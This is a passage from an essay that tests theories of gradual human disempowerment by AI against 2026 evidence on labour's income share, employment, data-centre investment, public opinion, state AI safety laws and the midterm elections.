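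Most of the decline in workers' share of income came before modern AI, though AI may be adding to it now. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the business figure peaked at 66.2 per cent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so at least 9 of the 13 points lost since the peak were gone long before ChatGPT. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dated the start of the fall to 2001.

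Employment figures don't suggest mass replacement of workers either. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reported that unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected it to gain about 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) pointed out that unemployment had fallen partly because people stopped looking for work, and that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. But the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the same year, so the number with jobs fell by only about 100,000. Carbonaro quoted one economist who blamed the shortage of workers on an ageing population and lower immigration.

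Workers can lose part of their share without losing their jobs. Hourly pay rose by 3.0 per cent over the year and prices by 3.7 per cent, while output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If these figures all described the same workers and products, labour's share would change by a factor of

1.030 / (1.037 × 1.021) ≈ 0.973.

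A share of 53 per cent would fall by about 1.4 percentage points in a year. This estimate is rough because the figures cover somewhat different groups and periods, but it shows why low unemployment does not guarantee that workers are keeping their place in the economy.

Carollo and colleagues thought the recent rise in productivity mostly reflected causes that predate generative AI. They found small and mixed effects on employment, mainly among people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expected most of the transition to come later. The effect on early-career workers deserves attention because Kulveit and colleagues predicted that employers would stop training people in skills that AI was about to acquire. But Carollo and colleagues' analysis dates mostly from June 2026, and AI has improved quickly since.

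For now, AI seems to be creating more demand for workers than it removes. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that went on imports, so the boom had raised GDP by only 0.3 per cent. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the gain was 0.6 per cent, and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower. Furman left out productivity gains, which he thought were small and debatable, and stressed that this was only one model.

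Furman's figures also give a rough idea of how much of the economy already serves machines. Americans spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. Other private investment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, and factory construction fell by 22 per cent in a year. The economy is still very far from Critch's production web, because people own the data centres and buy most of what they produce. But ownership of the gains is concentrated, with seven companies accounting for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. This fits better with the prediction that a few people will gain power than with the prediction that everyone will lose it.

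### Signs of resistance

Jedlička complained that the gradual accounts leave out society's reaction, much of which was visible by late 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys that all found this. In one of them, 73 per cent of people were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

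Some states have passed laws that address this concern. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

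These laws do provide negative feedback, but they mainly address accidents and misuse at a few large companies. They don't limit how many decisions a bank or government department can hand to AI, or protect workers' share of income. The penalties are also modest. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the companies the law covers.

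AI was also an issue in the congressional elections of November 2026. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats won both houses. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly and groups favouring safety did well. It also concludes that strong federal legislation is much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

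The election results count against one part of the argument for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expected AI companies to use their profits to win political influence, but in 2026 the companies' spending won them little. The economy still needs most people's work, though, so a harder test will come if AI replaces a large part of the workforce and voters try to impose limits that would cost the companies a lot of money.

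How long people have before that test depends partly on how fast institutions change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine when society feels the effects. AI might discover drugs much faster, for example, while clinical trials still take years. The paper treats existing institutions as a source of stability and calls for much more effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm when prevention fails. If the paper is right, people will stay useful for longer and have more time to notice what they are losing.

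Kapoor and colleagues do want some obstacles removed. They ask whether regulators can speed up drug testing, perhaps by replacing some trials with computer simulations, and they criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. Such changes may well be good for patients, so reasonable people will want to remove some of the delays that protect human influence.

In Critch's scenario, firms get around slow institutions by trading with partners that have also automated. Critch and Kapoor and colleagues therefore disagree about whether human bottlenecks will remain when firms can profit by avoiding them. The Federal Reserve's finding that most firms still make little use of AI favours Kapoor and colleagues for now. Stronger evidence would come from an industry in which some firms keep human approval for important decisions and others drop it. If customers and suppliers moved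 to the faster firms, and the cautious firms then abandoned their own checks, that would show Critch's mechanism operating in a real market.
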